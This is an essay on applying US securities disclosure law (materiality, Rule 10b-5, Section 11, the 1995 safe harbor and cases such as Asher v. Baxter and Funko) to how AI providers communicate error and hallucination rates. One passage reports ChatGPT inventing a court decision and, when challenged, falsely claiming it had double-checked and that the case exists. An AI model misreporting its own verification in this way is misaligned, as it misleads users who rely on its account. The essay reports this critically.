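# Securities disclosure law as a model for how AI products communicate reliability

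## What reliability means and how securities disclosure works

US securities disclosure law governs what a company must tell investors when it sells them stocks or bonds, and what it owes them if it misleads them. Since Congress laid its foundations in 1933 and 1934, courts and regulators have worked on how a seller should talk about things it is unsure of, a problem that companies selling artificial intelligence now share. A company has to be free to make uncertain claims, since almost everything investors want to know about its future is uncertain. But it should be liable for claiming more confidence than it has grounds for, and a warning general enough to fit any company should not protect it. Securities lawyers have definitions and tests for all of this. Using their law as a model for AI means asking which of those definitions and tests would still work for uncertain claims about how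 often a chatbot is wrong.

Providers, meaning the companies that offer AI products, currently address reliability mostly with a one-line notice. OpenAI's ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have carried similar notices.

"Can make mistakes" is true of all the models behind these lines, but their hallucination rates differ a great deal. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model produces one when it does not know the answer to a hard factual question. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini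 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's two models were then available only to selected users. The rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra.

### Where providers talk about errors

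Reliability here means how often a product gives correct results on the tasks people use it for, and how well it signals when it may be wrong. Providers address it most visibly in a one-line notice. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," as transcribed in Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*. *Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research*, a user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes the last word as "information" and calls the notice technically correct but beside the point. The user argues that people drift from creative help into factual research without noticing, and that a line about mistakes suggests isolated slips.

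The complaint dates back to at least 2023, when the notice warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" and the software developer Simon Willison called that a massive understatement. A provider needs to know little about its product to write such a line, as the bug tracker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows. In *Disclaimer*, an entry from January 2026, ngrato asked for an "Assistant can make mistakes" notice so that users would know the feature is not perfect. The open question in the entry was where to find the official wording, and the entry did not mention error rates.

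Almost nobody reads the terms of service behind the notice, but they matter most in a lawsuit. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, users agree that output "may not always be accurate", that they must evaluate it before using or sharing it, and that they use it at their sole risk. OpenAI offers the service "as is" and does not warrant that it will be accurate or error free. It caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Companies that build on OpenAI's models sign its separate *Business Terms*, which leave them to evaluate the output.

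None of this is unique to OpenAI. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists OpenAI's accuracy clause beside similar ones from Credit Karma, a personal finance company, and Whoop, which makes fitness trackers. ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer* labels this kind of clause common and counts it on 281 of 343 platforms, though the category probably includes looser wording than OpenAI's. The clauses also don't stop the product from doing what they warn about. OpenAI reworded its policy on legal and medical advice in October 2025, and some lawyers celebrated it as a ban, but ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for anyone who asked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025).

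Marketing implies more reliability than the terms do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has the headline "A new standard for professional work", and a later heading promises professional outputs "that match industry standards". A lawyer would take this to mean that the product meets the standard of their profession, but the terms forbid them from treating it as a substitute for professional advice.

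Providers also publish technical reports, usually called system cards, when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, the same day as the 59% figure. Much of its table of contents concerns dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. These are reasonable topics to report on, but a law firm choosing a research tool has other questions.

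The last channel is the tone of the answers, arguably the one users attend to most, because it is the only one they meet in every exchange. Willison's criticism in 2023 followed a case in which ChatGPT had invented a court decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When challenged, the chatbot apologized, claimed to have double-checked, and affirmed that the case "does indeed exist". OpenAI acknowledges the general problem on its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, under the words "Confidence isn't reliability", and advises users to verify quotes, data and references, but it gives no error rate there. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people respond to notices or to tone. But even a user who responded perfectly to all five channels would have trouble finding out how often the product is wrong.

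### Three true error rates

Reliability is hard to describe partly because "how often is it wrong?" has several answers. In a fictional example, a provider sells a legal research assistant to law firms by subscription. A tester asks it 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly and 18 wrongly, and declines the other 12.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 18 of 100 | 18% |
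| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 18 of 88 | about 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 18 of 30 | 60% |

All three figures are true, so the provider could put "wrong on only 18% of questions" on its website and a competitor could reply with "hallucinates 60% of the time" without either of them lying. For a lawyer with an answer on the screen, the middle figure is the useful one, because the assistant has already answered. The hallucination rate measures how often the assistant gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it has no correct answer to give. There were 30 such questions, and it answered 18 of them wrongly.

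Artificial Analysis uses this last definition, with one complication. In the paper that introduced the test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sorted answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a), and defined

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The firm's current page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps both formulas. A partly correct answer therefore counts as a failure but not as a hallucination. The fictional assistant gave no partly correct answers, so its accuracy is 70% and its hallucination rate is 60%.

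The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes only the questions the assistant did not answer correctly. Suppose the provider improves the assistant so that it answers 90 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Wrong answers have fallen by more than half, but the hallucination rate has risen from 60% to 80% (8 of 10) because the denominator has fallen by an even larger proportion.

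The same thing happens with real models. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was 48% and its hallucination rate 4%, so it was wrong on only about 2% of all questions. Artificial Analysis does not give Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy alongside its 50% hallucination rate, but it does give a net score of 48, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together, those two numbers imply that Claude was right on about 65% of questions and wrong on about 17%. Claude therefore gave considerably more right answers than Gemini, but also far more wrong ones. On these figures, Claude is the better model only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The harm is surely greater than that for a lawyer who might cite an invented case to a judge.

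The 59% figure also doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives false answers in ordinary use. The original test had 6,000 questions in 42 topics, from law to software engineering, and Jackson and colleagues made them hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer. They gave the models no search engine or other tools, and told them to answer only if confident. Version 1.1 is harder still, because the firm removed questions that too many models could answer. People ask chatbots easier questions, often with search switched on. In August 2025 the Free Press Journal, citing OpenAI, reported that GPT-5 gave incorrect responses about 10% of the time. Jackson and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. Both numbers can be right, because they come from different questions and very possibly different denominators, but a buyer who saw only one of them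 would get a badly wrong idea of the product.

Sampling error also makes a measured error rate uncertain. If a product gets 18 of 100 test questions wrong, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of about 12% to 27%.

### Calibration

A wrong answer does less damage if the user can see it coming. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: if a system is well calibrated, then of the answers it gives as 90% certain, 90% are right. The simplest measure of a failure is a subtraction:

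calibration gap = stated confidence − actual accuracy

If 75% of the answers that the assistant labels 90% certain are right, the gap is 90 − 75 = 15 percentage points. A lawyer who takes the 90% at face value would expect 10 wrong answers in 100 but get 25. A negative gap would mean that the system was underconfident.

For a whole product, one can average the size of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, weighted by the number of answers at each level. Suppose the assistant gave 88 answers. It gave 68 of them as 90% certain, and 51 of those were right (75%). It gave the other 20 as 99% certain, and 19 of those were right (95%). The gaps are 15 and 4 points, so the weighted average is (68 × 15 + 20 × 4) / 88 = 12.5 points.

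A system can be well calibrated without being right often. One that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is not much use for telling good answers from bad because every answer gets the same number. The fictional provider could nearly close its calibration gap by labeling every answer "80% certain", because 70 of its 88 answers are right. A disclosure about calibration would therefore have to include accuracy, and ideally some indication of how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones.

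Most chatbots convey confidence through words or tone and don't volunteer percentages. When a writer for the mathematics magazine Plus asked ChatGPT for the capital of France and how sure it was, it answered Paris and said, "I am completely certain about this". To measure calibration in ordinary use, someone must first decide what probability "completely certain" stands for.

### The structure of US securities law

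US securities disclosure law comes mainly from two statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which writes the detailed rules and enforces them. Neither statute lets the SEC stop a company from selling a bad investment. A company that sells securities, called an issuer, may offer shares in a business that will probably fail, provided it discloses the facts. Similar rules for AI would let the fictional provider sell an assistant that gets 18 questions in 100 wrong, as long as law firms could find that out before paying.

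Before a public offering, a company files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1 if it is selling shares to the public for the first time. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business to investors, presents audited accounts and lists the main risks. SEC staff review the draft and send comments, and sales can go ahead once the statement takes effect. The company then reports every year on Form 10-K, at shorter intervals in between (traditionally each quarter, on Form 10-Q), and on Form 8-K when certain events occur, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the annual and interim reports. Companies that raise money privately, as most start-ups do, can usually skip registration, but the rules against fraud still apply to them.

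Investors can compare two companies' figures because the SEC prescribes the forms and the accounting rules. AI buyers have no equivalent of Form 10-K that specifies which error rate a provider must report and what denominator to use.

Materiality limits what a public company has to disclose. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if reasonable shareholders would be substantially likely to see it as important to their vote. Courts apply the same test to decisions to buy and sell. For uncertain events, the Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) told judges to weigh the event's probability against its magnitude. That approach fits AI errors rather well. If an assistant invents a court decision once in a thousand answers, the error is rare, but it could still be material because a judge may sanction a lawyer who cites the invented decision in a filing.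 Misspelling names at the same rate probably wouldn't be material.

*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) is closer still. Matrixx sold a cold remedy, Zicam, and had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and therefore could not be material. The Court unanimously rejected this bright-line rule because reasonable investors, like doctors and regulators, act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. By the same reasoning, a provider could not dismiss a worrying internal test merely because it had only 100 questions. Not every bad result would be material, though, since the Court also said that the mere existence of adverse reports is not enough and that their source, content and context matter.

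The consequences of a false material statement depend heavily on where the company made it. The main antifraud rule is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the Exchange Act. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, including press releases and interviews | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
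| State of mind | Scienter: intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness | Irrelevant for the issuer; other defendants escape if they prove reasonable care |
| Reliance by the investor | Necessary, though courts often presume it | Usually unnecessary |
| Possible defendants | Whoever made the statement | The issuer, its directors, those who signed, the underwriters, and experts such as auditors for their own parts |
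| Time limit for private suits | Two years from discovery, five from the violation | One year from discovery, three from the offering |

Scienter is the main obstacle for plaintiffs under Rule 10b-5. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled out liability for mere negligence. Since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, private plaintiffs must also state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before they get access to the company's internal documents. (The same act created a safe harbor that protects certain statements about the future.) Under Section 11, by contrast, the issuer's liability is "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements" (*Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston*, 1983).

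Suppose the provider of the legal assistant is about to go public and states that its product is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions. The real figure is 18%, and the share price falls when this comes out. If the claim resulted from an engineer's honest spreadsheet error and appeared only in a press release, investors have no good case under Rule 10b-5. If the same claim was in the registration statement, the company is liable under Section 11 even though the error was innocent. If executives had the 18% result when they approved the claim, investors can sue under both.

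The example also shows a weakness in a pure fraud standard. A company that never tests its product has some protection because it has no results contradicting its claims, though publishing a confident figure without evidence may well count as reckless. Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for errors, because it must pay even for innocent ones. But it also encourages caution. Issuers under Section 11 have lawyers review every sentence, and a provider in that position might publish no error rate at all unless a rule required it.

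### Who can sue

The SEC can sue for civil penalties, the return of profits and court orders without showing that any investor relied on the statement or lost money. It still has to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but after *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), negligence is enough under some other provisions that cover the offer and sale of securities. The Justice Department can prosecute willful violations.

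Private investors bring the rest, mostly as class actions in which one lead plaintiff represents everyone who traded in a given period. Under Rule 10b-5, only people who bought or sold the security may sue, as the Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975). Someone who kept their shares, or decided against buying any, has no claim. Plaintiffs must also show that the misstatement caused their loss. Under Section 11, they must have bought shares issued under the faulty registration statement, as the Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023).

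Class actions under Rule 10b-5 depend on a presumption from *Basic v. Levinson*. In an efficient market, the share price reflects public information, including false information, so an investor who relied on the price has indirectly relied on that information, even without reading it. This is perhaps the hardest part of securities law to apply to AI products, because no market reprices a chatbot subscription each time someone publishes a new error rate. Users who sued over a reliability claim on the same theory would each have to show that they saw the claim and acted on it.

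Securities law also limits a company's ability to escape its duties by contract. Both statutes void any agreement by which an investor waives the company's duty to comply. Investors can still be required to arbitrate, though. The Supreme Court has enforced agreements that send customers' securities claims against their brokers to arbitration, and in September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a company's registration because its bylaws require shareholders to arbitrate. Users give up much more under OpenAI's consumer terms. Unless they opt out within 30 days, they must arbitrate and may not join a class action. The liability cap applies whatever the size of the loss.

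A law firm that bought the fictional assistant because of the 5% claim would have no remedy under either Rule 10b-5 or Section 11, because it bought a subscription, not a security. It would have to rely on its contract and on the ordinary law of sales and advertising. The vendor's shareholders, by contrast, would cite the 18% figure in their complaint.

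## Forward-looking statements and the safe harbor

US law gives special protection to forward-looking statements, meaning projections, plans and expectations about the future. If a provider advertises that "our assistant is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions" and the true figure is 18%, the claim is false when made. If the provider had instead written that the assistant "will be wrong on fewer than 5% of questions by next December", and the figure was still 18% that December, its shareholders might lose just as much money but would have a much weaker case. One way to qualify for the protection is to attach a good enough warning, so judges have had to work out what separates a warning that informs people from one that only shields the company from liability. The same question applies to notices like "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

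### The bespeaks-caution doctrine

Federal courts protected projections before Congress did. Under the bespeaks-caution doctrine, which the courts developed from the 1970s onward, investors cannot sue over a projection if the document containing it also gives specific warnings about the same subject. The doctrine rests on materiality. Someone who has read the warnings would not give the projection much weight, so it cannot have mattered much to the decision to buy.

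In the best-known case, Donald Trump's companies sold $675 million of bonds in 1988 to finish building the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay the bondholders, but it also warned that the casino was unfinished, had no operating history and might not earn enough to cover its debts. The casino did not earn enough, and the bondholders sued. In *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case because the warnings addressed the specific projection they were challenging. The court added that a general warning that an investment is risky would ordinarily not be enough.

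The doctrine doesn't excuse false statements of present fact, and it gives little protection to a company that knows more than it discloses. In 1996, a federal judge in New York compared such a company to a hiker who warns a companion that there might be a ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away. Most of the hard cases since then have been about whether a company knew the risk was worse than its warning suggested, and whether a court may consider that knowledge.

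### The 1995 statute

Congress wrote its own version of the protection into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. This safe harbor shields a forward-looking statement from liability if the speaker meets set conditions. It appears twice in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, in nearly identical words. Section 77z-2, *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, covers claims under the Securities Act of 1933, and section 78u-5 covers claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

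The safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC when they make the statement, along with their officers, directors and employees, outside reviewers they hire, and underwriters relaying the company's information. A start-up with only private investors usually doesn't qualify.

The definition of a forward-looking statement includes projections of revenue, earnings and other financial items, statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. It also includes management's plans and objectives for future operations, "including plans or objectives relating to the products or services of the issuer". A target error rate for next year's version of an AI product would count as one of these objectives.

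A defendant then needs only one of these to be true:

- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results materially different.
- The statement was immaterial.
- The plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. If the speaker was a company, an executive officer must have made or approved the statement with that knowledge.

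Recklessness is usually enough to establish scienter for a statement about the present, but the knowledge condition requires actual knowledge for a projection. If the provider's chief executive projects a 5% error rate without having read a report on their desk that predicts 12%, investors may be able to show recklessness, but they will struggle to show actual knowledge.

The safe harbor has a separate rule for oral statements, since an executive on a conference call can't read out several pages of risks. The speaker only has to say that the statement is forward-looking, that actual results might differ materially, and that a particular, readily available document explains why. That document must contain a meaningful caution. A chatbot also has little room for warnings, so this rule is a promising model for a short notice. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" roughly matches the warning that results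 might differ, but "Check important info" doesn't direct the user to any document. A useful document would have to contain error rates for the tasks people use the product for.

A company loses the safe harbor for statements about its business if, in the previous three years, it was convicted of certain crimes or had a government antifraud order against it. Issuers of penny stock never have the protection. The safe harbor also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a tender offer (a public bid to buy a company's shares), or a transaction that takes a company private. It doesn't cover offerings by partnerships and limited liability companies, or anything in a financial statement that follows standard US accounting rules, including a company's audited accounts.

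Companies publish a narrative by management next to their accounts. Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA* (2010) reported that the Second Circuit treated this narrative as separate, so projections in it can still qualify for the safe harbor despite the accounting exclusion. The exclusion for initial public offerings is the one most likely to hurt a young AI company. If the fictional provider put its 5% projection in the prospectus for its first share sale, the statute would not protect it however good the warnings were, and it would face near-strict liability under Section 11. It could still argue the bespeaks caution doctrine, which judges continue to use where the statute doesn't apply.

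The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so it doesn't stop the SEC from suing. The SEC can create further exemptions by rule, and it floated ideas for a new safe harbor in 2026. The statute also doesn't require anyone to update an old projection.

Judges are supposed to apply the safe harbor early, and they must consider the company's warnings on a motion to dismiss, normally before the plaintiffs have seen its internal documents. Judges therefore often lack the facts to check the warnings against, which causes much of the disagreement that follows.

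### When a warning is "meaningful"

Baxter, a maker of medical products, predicted in November 2001 that its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" the next year. In July 2002 it reported disappointing results, and its shares fell from $43 to $32. Shareholders alleged that Baxter had failed to disclose that its kidney division had missed internal budgets for years, that it had closed its lowest-cost dialysis plants, and that a sterility failure had cost it more than $10 million. Baxter replied that its annual report had warned of risks from competition, manufacturing capacity, product testing, regulators and interest rates, among others.

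Judge Frank Easterbrook (2004), in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*, held for the Seventh Circuit that this might not be enough. He complained that the statutory phrase "meaningful cautionary statements" was "not itself meaningful", the product of a compromise in Congress. Some legislators had wanted no safe harbor at all. Others had wanted one modeled on an older SEC rule that required no warning, only a reasonable basis for the projection. (For AI products, that might have been the better condition, since a provider would need test results to have a reasonable basis for projecting an error rate.)

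Easterbrook ruled out generic warnings such as "All businesses are risky". Baxter's warnings were more specific, but if that were enough, a company could list its lines of business, add that any of them might have problems, and so protect itself "even if a precipice was in sight". A company must name the main risks it faces when it makes a forecast, though it does not have to predict the particular event that ruins the forecast. It counted against Baxter that "the cautionary language remained fixed even as the risks changed". The court could not tell without internal documents whether Baxter had left out its main risks, so it let the case continue.

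A chatbot notice that says the model "can make mistakes" would do worse than Baxter's paragraph under this test, because the notice could stay the same through almost any change in the model's error rate.

The opinion also discusses a more useful warning, in which Baxter would have given a range, such as growth of 8% to 18%, or the probability of growth falling below 10%. Easterbrook thought this would help investors but held that the statute does not require it. Some business risks, such as a vote in Congress, are one-off events that are hard to quantify, and detailed disclosures can help a company's rivals more than its shareholders. These objections are weaker for AI reliability. A provider can run thousands of test questions and calculate a range from the results. An error rate for each area of law would give competitors some information, but much less than an account of how Baxter fixed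 a factory would.

Another part of *Asher* is harder to apply to AI products. Baxter's executives made some projections orally or in press releases, without repeating the warnings in the annual report. Easterbrook excused this because the plaintiffs relied on the presumption from *Basic v. Levinson*. If the share price reflected the optimistic statements, it also reflected the warnings. Chatbot users have no share price to rely on, so a warning for them probably has to appear where they will see it.

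*Asher* worried companies, but an early review by the law firm Paul, Weiss found that it had little effect outside the Seventh Circuit. Other appeals courts arrived at similar requirements separately. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the company had lost heavily on high-yield bonds and told investors in May 2001 that it expected much lower losses for the rest of the year. Dykema's *New Guidance for Protecting Forward-Looking Statements* (2010) reports that it then lost a further $826 million. American Express had warned of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". The SEC advised the court that such a warning fails if the company knew the deterioration was already under way, according to *SEC Warns that Disclosure of a "Possible Risk" is Misleading*.

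The Second Circuit agreed that the warning was poor because it was vague and had stayed much the same while the problem grew. Day Pitney's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Sets Safe Harbor Guidance* (2010) explains that American Express still won because the plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing that anyone actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbor's conditions are alternatives, so a company with a bad warning can still be protected if it did not know its forecast was false.

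In *In re Harman International Industries* (2015), the D.C. Circuit added that warnings must be accurate. Harman sold navigation devices for cars. In April 2007, its founder, Sidney Harman, told analysts that the company planned to sell 618,000 of them that fiscal year and that the "plan is proceeding". Shareholders alleged that a redesign had already made the older devices in the warehouse obsolete. The trial judge dismissed the case because the company had warned about fierce competition in this market, but the D.C. Circuit reversed. According to Simpson Thacher's *D.C. Circuit* (2015), warnings must be specific to the company and tailored to the projection. Justia's *In Re* (2015) reports that they also fail if they mislead about historical facts. Harman had warned about competition, but not about the alleged obsolescence of its stock. The Supreme Court declined to hear Harman's appeal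 in February 2016.

Companies can meet these standards. In a June 2026 review of recent cases, the law firm Katten describes a shareholder suit over slowing growth at MongoDB, which sells a database service called Atlas. MongoDB had warned that customers might use Atlas more slowly than it expected and had given reasons, including changes in customers' budgets and competing products. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in April 2026.

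A similar warning from the fictional provider, specific enough for a lawyer to act on, might read: "We expect an error rate below 5% by December, assuming that customers mostly ask about federal law. In our tests, errors were more common in questions about state procedure and about decisions from the past six months, so firms that do a lot of such work may see much higher rates."

### Whether a good warning protects a known falsehood

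Suppose the chief executive has read the engineers' forecast of 12% and projects 5% anyway, with careful warnings. The executive is lying about what the company expects, but several appeals courts would still protect the statement. The Eleventh, Sixth and Ninth Circuits held in *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), *Miller v. Champion Enterprises* (2003) and *In re Cutera* (2010) that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant once a projection comes with meaningful warnings.

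The statute's text supports the view that a good warning protects even a projection the speaker knew was false. It joins the conditions for protection with "or", as the court in *Slayton* agreed, according to Paul, Weiss (2010). The statute already protects everyone who did not know their projection was false. If knowledge also defeated a good warning, the warning would protect only people who were safe without it, and the clause would have no effect. Congress also wanted judges to dismiss weak cases before the expensive exchange of documents begins, which they could rarely do if an allegation of knowledge were enough to let a case proceed. And an investor who has an honest list of what could go wrong can discount the projection, so the lie may do little damage.

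The argument for considering what a company knew when judging its warnings starts with the word "meaningful". A warning that leaves out the main danger isn't meaningful, and it is hard to identify that danger without asking what the company knew. The Second Circuit took this view in *Slayton*, though it didn't need to decide the point. It thought the natural test was which major risks the company faced at the time, which "requires an inquiry into what the defendants knew".

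In *Asher* and *Harman*, the courts tried to judge warnings by objective facts rather than the speaker's state of mind. Harman International's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015) called this an evasion. It argued that the supposed facts about obsolete devices came from internal records and conversations, so the court was really judging the company's knowledge. It also borrowed *Asher*'s point that a safe harbor matters only when a company's disclosures are false or incomplete, and so would never protect anyone if every gap in a warning made it inadequate.

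Harman was right that someone has to look inside the company to find such facts. But whether devices in a warehouse are obsolete doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a warning can omit one major risk while disclosing others. Under *Asher*, a company that disclosed its main risks would keep its protection even if its forecast proved wrong and its list had gaps. The practical disagreement is mostly about whether a judge may compare the warning with evidence outside the document.

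It is difficult to see how a disclosure rule for AI reliability could work if courts could not consider what the provider knew when judging a warning, because the facts that would expose a bad warning are mostly the provider's own test results. For example, a legal research assistant's warning about errors in state procedure would look thorough even if tests had found that its worst problem was inventing federal cases. Letting courts consider test results would create a burden, since plaintiffs would demand test records in every lawsuit, but requiring providers to publish the main results would reduce it.

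### Warnings about things that have already happened

A company's risk warning is most misleading when it says something could happen that already has. Lawyers call lawsuits over such warnings hypothetical-risk claims. Investors in these cases sue over the warning itself, whereas in *Asher* and *Slayton* they sued over a projection and the company used the warning as its defense.

The Ninth Circuit has been the court most receptive to claims that a company misled investors by warning of a risk that had already materialized. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), Google had found a software bug that exposed users' private data for three years and kept it quiet, while its parent company's filings continued to warn that privacy problems "could" cause harm. In *In re Facebook* (2023), Facebook warned that outsiders might gain improper access to users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy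 Cambridge Analytica had done so. The court let both cases go ahead. Facebook objected that it had not known of any damage to its reputation when it filed the warning, but the court considered the breach itself enough to make the warning misleading. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook decision, heard argument in November 2024, and dismissed the case later that month without deciding it.

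Some courts have ruled the other way. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a case against the owner of KFC, the Sixth Circuit held that risk disclosures concern the future and are "not meant to educate investors on what harms are currently affecting the company". The decision is unpublished, which limits its force as precedent. The Third Circuit took a middle position in *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017). Globus had already dropped a distributor when it warned that losing one could hurt its sales. The court held that the warning was not misleading, because the risk it described was lower sales and the plaintiffs had not shown that sales were already suffering at the time. In 2025, the Second Circuit let a claim proceed against Peloton, the maker of exercise bikes. Peloton had warned that it might have excess inventory when, according to the plaintiffs, it was already selling surplus stock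 at a discount.

So courts have to decide whether the event or the harm must already have happened. Under *Facebook*, the event can be enough, but under *Globus*, a company can warn that an event might cause harm, even after the event, until the harm occurs.

The most important recent decision concerns Funko, which makes collectible vinyl figures of characters from films and television. Old figures may be impossible to sell, and in 2019 the company wrote off $16.8 million of inventory. Its 2022 filings warned that it "could have excess inventory" and cited the 2019 loss as an example. According to the shareholders' complaint, Funko already had excess inventory. By summer, 300 to 500 shipping containers sat in the parking lot of its new Arizona warehouse, and workers were searching for lost inventory up to 120 times a day. The share price fell 59% in one day in November 2022.

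Judge Salvador Mendoza (2026), in *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc*, held for the Ninth Circuit that Funko's shareholders could sue over the company's inventory warnings. A warning that something might go wrong implies that it hasn't yet. That implication is about the present, so the safe harbor and its actual-knowledge requirement don't apply. Plaintiffs must still prove scienter in the ordinary way, and whether the warnings were materially misleading remains a question for trial.

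The court treated some warnings differently. Funko had also warned that a planned software upgrade might run late. When it did, Funko announced the delay and warned of "further delays", and the court found nothing false in that. The safe harbor protected the chief financial officer's prediction that Funko would need more warehouse capacity only "down the road", even though the company rented extra storage about two weeks later.

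Lyle Roberts, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, published the main criticism within weeks, in a commentary that the Washington Legal Foundation reposted. He argued that every projection implies that the speaker currently knows of no undisclosed fact that seriously undermines it. If that implied statement about the present is enough to remove the safe harbor's protection, plaintiffs can remove it from nearly any projection by pointing to some undisclosed fact. Roberts would treat a risk that has already materialized as one such fact and require proof of actual knowledge. John Jenkins (2026), in *Forward-Looking Statements*, relayed the criticism and added that judges have sometimes "twisted themselves into a knot" to avoid applying the safe harbor.

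Roberts is right that the court's wording has a real weakness, but the decision is narrower than the argument suggests. The court left the warehouse prediction protected even though the shareholders alleged that the warehouse was already far over capacity. It repeated its earlier rule that a projection loses protection only if it contains a concrete claim about a specific current or past fact. General optimism about the future contains no such claim. Companies can also comply easily, since one that has excess inventory can replace "could have" with "have", much as Funko did with its software delay.

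Business groups wanted the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision in *Funko*. The Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief in April, and its *WLF Urges Ninth Circuit to Grant Rehearing En Banc* (2026) presents the decision as a threat to the risk disclosures that the SEC requires. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported rehearing in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States*. The Ninth Circuit refused on September 2, 2026, and the panel amended its opinion to add that falsity was even clearer in *Funko* than in *Alphabet* or *Facebook*, because the harms had already happened and were continuing. The foundation maintains, in *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko, Inc* (2026), that the ruling creates a split among the appeals courts.

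### Five claims about the assistant

The safe harbor limits private securities lawsuits, which a product subscription gives no right to bring, so it does not govern what a provider tells its users. Its distinctions still help sort claims about reliability. The last column of the table assumes that a provider with publicly traded shares made the same claim to its investors, outside the settings the safe harbor excludes.

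| Claim | Kind | Safe harbor, if made to investors |
|---|---|---|
| "Scored 70% on our test" | Past fact | None |
| "Our next version will be wrong on fewer than 5% of questions" | Projection | Yes, with meaningful warnings or without actual knowledge of falsity |
| "Errors fell by half this year and will fall by half again next year" | Mixture | Only for the part about next year |
| "Will be right on your cases" | Mixture | Doubtful |
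| "May make mistakes" | Present fact in the form of a warning | Doubtful |

The 70% score is the easiest to classify. The provider ran the test and either got that result or didn't, so no warning about the future can correct a false number. A true number can still mislead, for example if the test was unusually easy. The claim about the next version is clearly forward-looking, because that version doesn't exist yet and the figure is an objective for a product.

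When a statement mixes fact with prediction, courts separate the two if they can. "Errors fell by half this year" is a claim about the past, and the provider can't bring it under the safe harbor by adding a prediction to the same sentence. A prediction can rest on assumptions and still be forward-looking. If the provider assumes that its engineers will finish a new search tool by spring, that assumption is forward-looking too.

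The claim that an AI assistant "will be right on your cases" is hard to classify. Nobody knows what the future cases will be about, but the assistant's accuracy is a property it already has. A buyer would therefore take the claim as a description of the product, like "this car will do 150 miles an hour". It also fits the statutory definition of a forward-looking statement badly, since it is neither a financial projection nor a plan of management. If courts protected it as a projection, a provider could protect any false accuracy claim by changing "is" to "will be". A disclosure rule for AI would have to prevent this, perhaps by treating any claim about a product already on sale as a claim about the present.

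### Does "can make mistakes" mislead?

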